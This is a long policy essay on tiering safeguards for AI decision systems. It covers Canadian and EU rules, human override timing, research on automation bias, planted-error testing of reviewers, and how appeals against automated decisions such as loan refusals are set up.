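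Under the draft text, this project no longer needs two expert reviewers with independent reports, only one reviewer, and the deputy head can approve it without going to the Treasury Board. A person must still make the final decision, and clients still get individual reasons. The same deduction can move any raw score from 129 to 149 points out of Level IV.

The deduction has a greater effect lower on the scale. A project with 95 points scores 56.2%, which is Level III. Strong mitigation reduces it to 80.75 points, or 47.8%, which is Level II, where the software may decide without direct human involvement. The same drop in level is possible for raw scores from roughly 87 to 99 points. Good data and privacy practices are worth having, but they are a poor substitute for a person who can see that a particular refusal makes no sense.

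A department can also reach the 62 points without consulting anybody, because consultation carries only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. Departments also get some credit for things they must do anyway. For example, the mitigation questions on procedural fairness ask about the recourse process, but every department must offer recourse at every level. The deduction does not always change the level. A project with 70 points scores 41.4%, and strong mitigation lowers it to 59.5 points, or 35.2%, which is still Level II.

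Very little of the score concerns reliance. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists three questions directly related to it: whether automation is full or partial, whether the system makes decisions that require judgement, and whether it does something that no person currently does. All three are in the impact area, which has 20 questions and 52 points. If the questions in that area were weighted equally, these three would carry about 8 of the 169 total points, or under 5%, though the actual weights may differ. A few questions elsewhere are indirectly related, such as whether the department has a non-automated alternative if the system fails. None of the risk questions covers how often officers depart from the system's output.

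The questionnaire covers severity better. It covers whether the effects are reversible and how long they last, and it rates the impact on rights, health and economic interests separately. It omits how quickly the effects occur and how likely the victim is to notice. The department reports the proportion of its clients to whom the system will apply, rather than the number. A program used on all 200 clients of a small office therefore gets a higher answer than one used on 200,000 of a large department's million clients, although the second could harm a thousand times as many people.

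The most worrying rule is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's instruction that a department choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. A department that has not looked into a risk thus gets the same points as one that has looked and found none. Assuming the worse answer until evidence rules it out would mean extra work for some departments but would reward them for investigating.

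### Added scores and lookup tables

Adding up points lets a low rating in one area offset a high one in another. A Canadian project with the maximum of 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 30.8%, which puts it in Level II, where software may decide alone. To reach Level III, it would need about 35 more points from areas such as project management and data. A project with no impact points but the maximum everywhere else would have 117 points, or 69.2%, and a person would have to make every final decision. No real project would look quite like either, since the areas overlap, but the examples show how poorly the score can reflect the harm that a client would suffer.

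The weights are also hard for outsiders to defend. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board assigned points to each question by judging its significance relative to the others. That is a reasonable way to start, but a reader who sees a final score of 65.4% may mistake a sum of many judgements about importance for a measurement.

The illustrative lookup table is nearly equivalent to a sum. If the three levels of reliance and of severity are numbered from 1 to 3, adding the two ratings and subtracting 2 gives the tier in every cell except the one where both ratings are lowest. There the sum gives 0 and the table gives Tier 1. The IMDRF table follows the same arithmetic. In both tables, a low rating on one axis offsets a high one on the other, so severe harm with low reliance gets only Tier 2.

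The trade-off in the table is smaller and easier to see. The table has only two ratings and nine cells, so anyone can point to the cell for severe harm and low reliance and argue that it should be Tier 3. A court service that agreed could change that one cell. In a score summed from 65 questions, nobody can find the equivalent cell, and adding points to one question changes the score of every system it applies to.

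Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that tables of this kind can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Here, a fault that could kill one patient and one that could kill a thousand are both rated "severe". The table is good enough for setting minimum safeguards, but a hospital with money for only one audit should not use it to choose between two systems in the same tier.

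A detailed questionnaire is still useful for collecting facts, and a department that filled in Canada's would find many risks that a nine-cell table omits. The department could then use the answers to rate reliance and severity separately, and look up the tier.

### Categories of use in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns tiers without using a score. It bans a few practices, lists uses that count as high-risk, and adds lighter transparency duties for systems such as chatbots. The high-risk list in Annex III includes tools for assessing the risk of reoffending, systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, and software that triages emergency patients. A separate provision classifies AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, as high-risk. Self-driving cars are largely outside these duties because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle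 approval rules.

Every high-risk system must meet the same core requirements, however heavily people rely on it. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

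Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask for one when a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient misdiagnosed by a medical device may therefore have no claim under Article 86, while a defendant given a wrong risk score has one.

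The dates when these duties take effect are now uncertain. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for most of them and a year later for those covering AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements until no later than December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for regulated products. Many guides still give August 2026 as the deadline, so an organisation should check the current consolidated text of the Act for its date.

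Categories let a hospital or a court look up its duties before it buys a system, and prevent it from lowering those duties with good answers about data quality. The disadvantage is that the Act treats very different situations alike. A risk score falls in the same class, with the same requirements, whether a judge glances at it after reaching a conclusion or copies it.

Reliance does affect a system's classification through one exemption. Under Article 6, a system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The developer makes that assessment, which creates the familiar temptation to describe the system as a minor aid. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, that is, use personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour or character. A tool like OxRec does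 this, so the "mirror" argument would probably not help it.

The Act also requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but only from some users. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) lists these as public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing insurance risks. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, points out that these organisations assess themselves, with few procedural requirements. Canada asks an outside expert to confirm the rating from Level II upwards, which makes its scheme stronger on this point.

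### Whether a detained person's rights should depend on AI

The objection that a wronged person has the same grievance whether or not a computer was involved is most pressing when someone loses their liberty. Suppose the authorities wrongly hold two people for thirty days, one because an officer misread a file and the other because an officer followed a faulty risk score. If safeguards increase with reliance on AI, the second person seems to get a better right to challenge the detention than the first.

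Ordinary rights of appeal stay the same in every tier, and only the AI-specific safeguards vary. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone in detention to have a court decide speedily whether the detention is lawful, whatever method the authorities used. A tier may add to that right but not reduce it. Similarly, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists recourse among the baseline duties, which do not vary with the impact level.

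A lawyer can discover that a file was misread by checking it, but finding two swapped formulas requires the code and its version history, and perhaps a statistician. Without extra safeguards such as logs and audits, the second detainee would have the same right to appeal as the first but a much smaller chance of winning. Hundreds of other people may also have the same false score, and one detainee's successful appeal would not help them.

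Severity is easier to defend than reliance as a reason for treating people differently, because the law already uses it that way. The 2023 text of Canada's Directive defines procedural fairness as a legal requirement that varies with the significance of a decision and its effect on rights. So a person facing detention can expect a fuller hearing than one facing a parking fine, whether or not a computer is used in the decision.

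The reply is weaker where there is no ordinary appeal to preserve. A rejected job applicant or a customer refused by an insurer often has no recourse short of a lawsuit. If the harm is moderate and reliance is low, the illustrative table gives that person only Tier 1, which provides logs and a way to report errors but no right to an answer. Where there is no ordinary appeal, an organisation should offer human review on request whatever its reliance rating, because otherwise the person's ability to challenge the decision at all would depend on that rating.

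## Providing a human override that works in time

At Tier 3 and above in the illustrative table, somebody must be able to block an AI output before it takes effect. An organisation can formally meet that requirement by adding a "reject" button, but the button doesn't help if staff are afraid to press it. A 2022 White House blueprint for automated systems, now archived, describes a patient whose hospital refused her pain medication because its software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were "afraid to override the system", and she went without the medication.

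An override works only if the person in charge notices the problem, understands it, has the authority to act, faces no penalty for acting and finishes before the harm occurs. At the hospital, the patient had noticed and understood the problem herself, but the doctors were too afraid to act. Research on oversight lists similar conditions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) names knowledge of the system, power to affect the outcome, attention and motivation. *From model failure to system harm*, on AI safety in healthcare, adds "cognitive space", which a nurse with forty alerts on the screen does not have.

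Extra work can also act as a penalty for overriding. If a reviewer must write a justification to reject an output but can accept one with a click, each rejection takes longer, and a reviewer with a daily quota will probably reject fewer. Loyalty to an employer has a similar effect. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, held interviews and workshops with 13 people from human resources and banking who had taken part in an experiment on hiring and lending. When their own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, participants put the company first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. A manager can put that guidance in writing, ask for a short reason for every acceptance and rejection, and leave overrides out of performance targets.

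The override also has to reach everything that depends on the old decision. The White House blueprint says the new decision should go into every component of the system, and the organisation should undo any consequences of the old one. For example, correcting the medication history on a doctor's screen achieves little if the pharmacy's copy still lists the dog's prescriptions.

### The time budget

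Adding up the time an operator needs for each step can show whether a human override would work in time. Suppose a machine develops a fault that causes harm six seconds after the first visible sign. The operator needs two seconds to notice the sign, three to understand it and two to act. The override therefore takes seven seconds, one second too long, even if the operator makes no mistake.

For the override to work, this has to hold:

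time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time to harm

It is easy to forget the time a machine takes to respond. Pressing a stop button doesn't protect a person in front of a moving robot arm until the arm has stopped. In the example, a louder alarm might cut the time to notice from two seconds to one. The total would then be six seconds, which equals the time to harm and still leaves no time for the machine to respond. A sensor that detects the fault three seconds earlier would help more, because it would raise the time to harm to nine seconds.

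Designers should plan for slow operators as well as average ones. Suppose an operator has six seconds to prevent harm after a fault. If operators take five seconds on average but one in five needs more than six, about one fault in five will still cause harm. Studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car also find wide variation in response times. Tests can underestimate these times, since someone who expects a fault in the next ten minutes will usually react faster than someone who has watched an uneventful screen all night.

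### Choosing a design by the time to harm

The designs below are listed from the one that delays the machine longest to the one that needs no human reaction. The times are approximate.

| Design | How it works | Time to harm it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The system waits until a person agrees | Hours or days, if waiting is harmless | Approval becomes routine as cases pile up |
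| Veto window | The system waits for a fixed time, then acts unless a person objects | Minutes to hours | The action goes ahead if nobody looks |
| Interruption during action | The system acts while a person watches and can stop it | From about ten seconds to several minutes | Attention drifts |
| Reversal afterwards | The system acts at once and a person can undo the result | Days or longer, or any time if a correction fully repairs the harm | It cannot undo injury or death |
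| Automatic safe state | The machine detects danger and moves to a condition that engineers chose in advance | Less than a person needs to respond, often a few seconds | Sensors can miss the danger, and the "safe" state may have dangers of its own |

Waiting for human approval can also cause harm, as it would in emergency braking. Approval suits a decision to end someone's benefit, because the payments can continue while an officer reads the file. A bank that suspects fraud may have to block a card at once and let an employee unblock it later, which is acceptable if the customer can reach the employee quickly and has another way to pay.

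An automatic safe state still depends on human judgement, but people make that judgement months earlier, when they decide what counts as danger and how the machine should respond. For a trading program, the safe state might be to stop trading once losses pass a limit. Other machines may have no safe state. A car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard, and a pump that shuts off a heart drug may kill the patient. If no person is fast enough to intervene and no safe state exists, the organisation should slow the system down, restrict it to less dangerous work or not use it.

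Moreira and colleagues are inconsistent about human override. Their criteria state that high-stakes systems, with healthcare and autonomous vehicles as examples, "must support immediate human override". But they concede that people cannot challenge systems faster than human reaction time, such as trading bots and autonomous weapons, in real time, and they suggest audits after the event as an alternative. An audit may prevent later accidents, but it doesn't help people who have already been harmed. Their autonomy scale has no step for a machine that stops itself. A better requirement would be that either a person or an automatic mechanism must stop the action before it causes harm.

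Their radiology case study also shows that a system can score well on contestability without a real-time override. The hospital's system allows only retrospective review, although the matrix requires a real-time override for a system with high reliance and high risk. The recommended improvements don't add one, yet they raise the system's Contestability Assessment Score from 0.551 to as much as 0.927 out of 1, because none of the score's eight properties specifically measures whether a person can intervene in time.

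### Whether people catch AI errors

People may still miss an error when they have enough time to catch it. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that such policies can do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. Part of the evidence came from a 2019 study, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

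Newer experiments mostly support Green's doubts. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people four minutes to pick three of five job candidates. Two white candidates and two from one other racial group were similarly qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice favoured the white candidates about 49% of the time. That figure rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the candidates from the other group. Some participants who rated the advice as poor still moved towards it.

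The candidates were similarly qualified, so no single recommendation was clearly wrong. A careful reviewer could accept each one and still help produce a biased result, because the bias was visible only in the totals. Case-by-case override is therefore a weak protection against discrimination, and someone also has to examine the pattern across many decisions.

A warning may not help much either. In their main experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow the AI's advice as the first group was. This may be partly because participants' pay depended on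 how well a chosen applicant performed, and they may have expected the generic AI to predict that well. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

Doctors have more expertise to draw on, but they miss errors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each diagnosed six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Bhargav Patel, in the newsletter AI-Rx, gives average scores of 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. If the whole 11.6-point gap came from the three flawed cases, the first group scored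 about 23 points lower on those cases.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show how strong the effect can be, but they don't measure how often it happens in real clinics, where an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust.

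Doctors may also fail to learn from results that contradict the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians whether to treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered whichever label they had. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision, but on average they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They also judged the drug more effective in the "highly sensitive" group. The physicians had only labels and outcomes to go on, so they knew far less about each patient than they would in practice.

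Another limit is that people can't correct an error they would have made themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with participants recruited online. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception, among other things. The AI was wrong on about 31% of the questions, and people answered less than a third of those correctly, or 8.9% of all questions. The AI's stated confidence was little help in finding the questions that people got right and it got wrong.

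Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least sure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the 37.7% the AI achieved alone. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. The improvement was not statistically significant where the AI was wrong. Specialists would presumably catch more errors in their own field than these participants did, though AI models have also improved since.

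### Where oversight has helped

The best evidence on the other side comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in a US county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For some families, the team could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would go into foster care. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in this group, and the overall rate of investigation did not rise. The workers did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That estimate comes from modelling, because the county could not let the algorithm decide by itself.

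The social workers had advantages that the participants in most experiments lacked. They knew the details of the new allegation, while the score came from past records, and they discussed each family as a group. *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial, also found that specialists could help. Cardiologists who worked with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the fabrications, and the combination made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would leave out any fabrications they missed.

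Neither result fully contradicts Green's doubts. The child protection trial tested a useful algorithm, and nobody knows whether the same teams would have noticed a broken one, such as OxRec with its swapped formulas. But the trial suggests giving reviewers information that the AI lacks and colleagues to discuss it with.

A better display may not help reviewers catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising AI agents that wrote code. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Many ran tests, but not the ones that would have exposed the defect. An organisation therefore can't rely on its reviewers'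 own accounts to learn whether they catch errors. Published studies won't answer the question either, because most experiments use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

### Testing with planted errors

A more direct method is to plant errors in reviewers' ordinary work. An expert takes an old case with a well-established answer, gives it a fictitious name and changes the AI output so that it is wrong in one known way. The case then goes into the normal queue. The software holds back whatever the reviewer decides, so that no patient gets the wrong drug and no false record reaches a court. Afterwards the reviewer learns that the case was a test. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

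The block must work even if the reviewer misses the error, so the organisation should check the block before planting any errors. If a test case could trigger another action, such as an automatic order to the pharmacy, the organisation should run the test in a separate copy of the system.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, introduces one known error and compares how reviewers respond under neutral instructions and when explicitly told to check for errors. Reviewers who find the error only when told to look have the necessary skill but aren't using it in daily work. They probably need a lighter caseload more than another course. The protocol was developed on a problem in organic chemistry and would need trials with clinical cases before being used in patient care.

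A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 13 of 20 planted errors, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so they may be missing more than half of all errors or fewer than one in five. Even if they caught all 20, the true rate could be as low as 84%. If they caught 130 of 200, also 65%, the interval would narrow to between 58% and 71%.

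Collecting 200 results takes time because planted errors must be rare enough not to put reviewers on their guard. If one case in every hundred is a test, 200 tests require 20,000 cases. A reviewer who handles 300 cases a day would need about 67 working days, while a team of ten could finish in seven. But each member of the team would see only about 20 planted errors, too few to show much about that person's performance.

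The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Reviewers will easily spot an impossible record, such as one for a pregnant 90-year-old man, so a high score on such cases would be misleading. A single planted case also can't show whether reviewers would notice a bias like the one in the hiring experiment. For a real-time override, the equivalent test is to plant a fault in a simulator and count how many operators bring the machine to safety before the simulated harm occurs.

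### What a low override rate means

Many organisations already record how often reviewers override an AI, but the figure is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose two hospitals each review 1,000 outputs and override nine, all correctly. In the first hospital, the AI made ten errors, so reviewers missed one. In the second, it made 90, so they missed 81. Both hospitals report an override rate of 0.9%, even though the second has a much less accurate AI and its reviewers miss most of the errors.

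A high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one, since the AI may be giving poor advice or the reviewers may be rejecting good advice. Managers should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

A planted-error test makes the override count more useful by helping to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers correctly overrode 26 outputs last month and catch 65% of planted errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the AI made about 26 / 0.65 = 40 errors, and reviewers missed about 14. But if the 65% is based on only 20 planted errors, the number missed could be anywhere from about 6 to 34.

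## Setting up appeals for the people affected

Reviewers inside an organisation will miss some AI errors, and the person who suffers the result may be the first to notice. An appeal is a request by that person, or someone acting for them, to have the decision reviewed and changed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of Aisha, who applies for her first mortgage. The bank's automated system refuses her because the debt-to-income ratio it has on file is too high, but that ratio is wrong.

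Suppose Aisha earns 5,000 a month and the file shows debt payments of 2,400, or 48% of her income. The file still includes 700 a month for a car loan she has paid off, so the true ratio is 34%. The bank's model estimates an 84% chance that she will repay the mortgage, and the bank lends only above 90%.

### From notice to remedy

Aisha can't contest the system's part in the refusal unless she knows it had one. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a US workshop about automated decisions in government, recommends two kinds of notice. An agency should tell the public before it adopts a system, so that people can object before it affects large numbers of them. It should also tell each person if an automated process decided their case in whole or in part, and give enough detail to show what they would need to present to contest the decision. Aisha needs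 a notice that tells her what to do, such as "You can challenge this by sending proof of your current debts", rather than a general statement such as "we may use automated tools".

The reasons must be equally specific. If she is told "your debt payments are 48% of your income" rather than "affordability criteria not met", she can find the error with a calculator.

A person appealing a decision needs access to the record, meaning the data about her, the output and the software version. Landau and colleagues add that an agency must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it. If a bank has since replaced its model and kept no copy, it can't tell whether an incorrect ratio changed the decision. Landau and colleagues also want government contracts to stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

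People should be able to file an appeal without a lawyer. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes struggle with confusing paperwork, scarce free legal help and taking time away from work or caring duties. A relative or adviser should therefore be able to file for them, by phone or on paper as well as online.

If the decision would cause harm during the appeal, the organisation should suspend it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments, partly because a person with no income would struggle to challenge the decision. Suspension works less well for a refusal. The bank can hardly lend Aisha the money provisionally, but it can hold the interest rate it quoted her until the appeal is decided.

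The reviewer should have had no part in the first decision and should not report to whoever made it. Rerunning the same software on the same data would only produce the same refusal. To limit automation bias, the reviewer should record a judgement based on the file before seeing the AI output. Landau and colleagues recommend special training for these reviewers, and a right for people to present relevant facts that the software leaves out. For example, if the law asks whether care is medically necessary, people must be able to prove it with facts other than those the software considers.

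The answer should state which evidence the reviewer accepted or rejected, and why. If Aisha wins, the bank should make a new decision using correct data and the original interest rate, and send the corrected file to everyone who received a copy. It should also check whether other customers' files still list loans they have paid off.

The illustrative tiers could add to an appeal as follows:

| Tier | What it adds to an appeal |
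|---|---|
| 1 | A log of the data, output and software version; a channel for reporting errors, with no right to an answer |
| 2 | The full appeal, from notice to remedy; suspension if the person shows that waiting would cause harm |
| 3 | Suspension by default, unless that would do more harm; external checks on a sample of appeals; published totals |
| 4 | Referral of any suspected shared fault to whoever has the power to suspend the system |

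Aisha's refusal combines moderate severity with high reliance, so it falls in Tier 3.

### What evidence can overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the decision maker's own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it accepts some risk and lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. It can be wrong about whether Aisha would repay, or about what her true details imply for her chance of repaying. These two errors correspond to the top two of four levels of contestability:

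| Level | What the challenger can show | Evidence that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the fact that matters, such as whether Aisha would repay | Overruling evidence that the system did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given the person's true details and the accepted risk | Incorrect data; disagreement among equally good models |
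| Somewhere contestability | The system decides wrongly for someone similar, who may be a different person | Counterfactual explanations; Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The system's estimate is off for someone similar, perhaps without changing any decision | LIME |

The lower two levels contain the standard tools of explainable AI, and Freiesleben and colleagues prove that these tools can't reach a higher level, even when combined with sound human intuitions. A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the bank tells Aisha that it would have approved her at a ratio of 47% instead of 48%. She may object that two applicants this similar deserve the same answer. If she is right, the bank has made a mistake with one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other applicant.

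LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around Aisha's case, which shows whether each factor raises or lowers the estimate. If a higher income lowered the estimate, and the formula fitted closely enough, the model would have an error somewhere among cases similar to hers. Correcting that error might only raise Aisha's estimate from 84% to 86%, and she would still be refused. Anchors finds a few conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. If those conditions conflict with what a person considers a sufficient reason, this again proves only that the model has an error somewhere among similar cases.

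The intuitions can also be wrong. A bank can fairly refuse a loan to a 17-year-old and grant one to an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and some people with very high incomes have irregular earnings that make them riskier borrowers.

An error in the input data is much stronger evidence. If Aisha proves that her ratio is 34% and the model then puts her chance of repaying at 95%, the bank can't stand by the refusal without doubting its own model. This argument depends on the model being correct, so it would have failed against OxRec, the Dutch reoffending tool with the swapped formulas. Rerunning that software with corrected facts would have produced another wrong score. An appeal process therefore also needs to allow proof that the software departs from its design. Freiesleben and colleagues don't include this among the three kinds of evidence they discuss.

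Overruling evidence consists of facts the system never considered. For example, if software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The model has no input for drafts, so a person has to decide how much they count. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this often becomes a negotiation.

The third kind of evidence comes from the choices that developers make when they train a model. Some of these choices are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but reach different decisions about the same person. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse Aisha while 30 approve her. At least 30% of the models are wrong about her, because 70 are wrong if she should be approved and 30 are wrong if she should be refused. In general, the minimum share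 of models that are wrong about a person is the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse.

Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as a ground for reversal unless the bank has good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. The disagreement seems to be weaker evidence than the other two kinds. A model picked at random from the set has at least a 30% chance of misjudging Aisha, but that doesn't show that this particular refusal was wrong, since the 70 models that refused her may be right. It is still a good reason for a person to look at her case. This evidence also takes a lot of work to produce, because the bank would have to train and check many models.

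### How much evidence should start a review

Huang and Grote ask for less, because their definition of contestability requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, which they distinguish from enough evidence to overturn the decision. Aisha would meet the standard for a review with a letter confirming that she has paid off the car loan, because the letter shows a serious possibility of error. She would meet the standard for overturning the decision once the bank had rerun the application with the right ratio and the result had changed.

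A counterfactual explanation can be useful by the lower standard. If the bank tells Aisha that it would have approved a ratio below 40%, she will immediately see the error, because hers is 34%. But many counterfactuals are true at once, and the bank could instead tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which would leave the error hidden. Huang and Grote warn that an organisation may prefer to give the explanation that causes it the least trouble. They conclude that asking applicants to confirm their records is easier and more reliable for errors like Aisha's.

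Suspected discrimination is harder to check because someone has to test characteristics in combination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white when it would have accepted a white man with the same record, even though changing only her race or only her sex makes no difference. With one alternative for each characteristic, three characteristics give 7 combinations to test and ten give 1,023.

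Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, since unlimited questions could let someone copy the model or infer private information. They also suggest case workers who know the law, the subject and the results of earlier appeals, because people often don't know which of their circumstances matter. In their example, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably from too little iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the link between a vegan diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him. A case worker with medical knowledge could help him recognize this as a ground for appeal. Huang and Grote accept that case workers are costly, but leave open how much cost is reasonable.

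An appeal office can use the lower standard to decide whether to accept an appeal and the higher one to decide whether to change the original decision. If it required proof of error at the start, many people would fail because they lack records that only a review would uncover.

### The right to contest under Article 22

In the European Union, the main legal basis for such appeals is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can at least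 obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that allows automation must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not specify who should carry out the review, how much evidence a person needs or whether the decision should be put on hold during the review.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The case, *SCHUFA Holding*, concerned a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks to use in their decisions. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Landau and colleagues make the same point with a loan officer who may approve only applicants with scores above 580, and so has nothing left to decide when an applicant scores 580. The ruling also makes measurements of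 reliance legally useful. The court set no percentage, but a switch rate of 95% would be good evidence that a lender draws strongly on the score.

The second leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side. A counterfactual explanation may therefore satisfy the duty to explain, even though Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it is too weak to overturn the decision. They read the regulation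 as arguably giving people a right to stronger evidence, including "what if" questions and the extent of disagreement among models, though neither ruling goes that far.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would loosen Article 22 to make automated decisions easier. An early compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Campaigners were still appealing to legislators on 19 November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition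 lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a new text.

### Staffing the appeals office

Suppose an agency makes 50,000 decisions a year and people appeal 4% of them. At 45 minutes each, those 2,000 appeals take 1,500 hours, slightly less than one full-time job. If clearer notices raise the appeal rate to 12%, the agency has 6,000 appeals, which take 4,500 hours. It then needs between two and three reviewers instead of one, even though its decisions are no worse, so it has a reason to keep its notices vague.

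If the budget stays at 1,500 hours, the agency can finish 2,000 appeals in the year and will have 4,000 waiting at the end. The last person in the queue will wait another two years. The reviewer could instead finish all 6,000 by spending 15 minutes on each, which is enough time to correct a debt ratio but not to weigh a student's drafts or a medical history.

People soon hear from neighbours and advisers that an appeal takes years or always ends in the same answer, and many stop filing. Those who need a quick decision or can't spare the time will probably give up first. The challenge rate may then fall back to 4%, and a manager who interprets the drop as a sign of satisfaction will see no reason to increase the budget. The budget should therefore grow with the number of appeals, and the agency should publish its waiting times.

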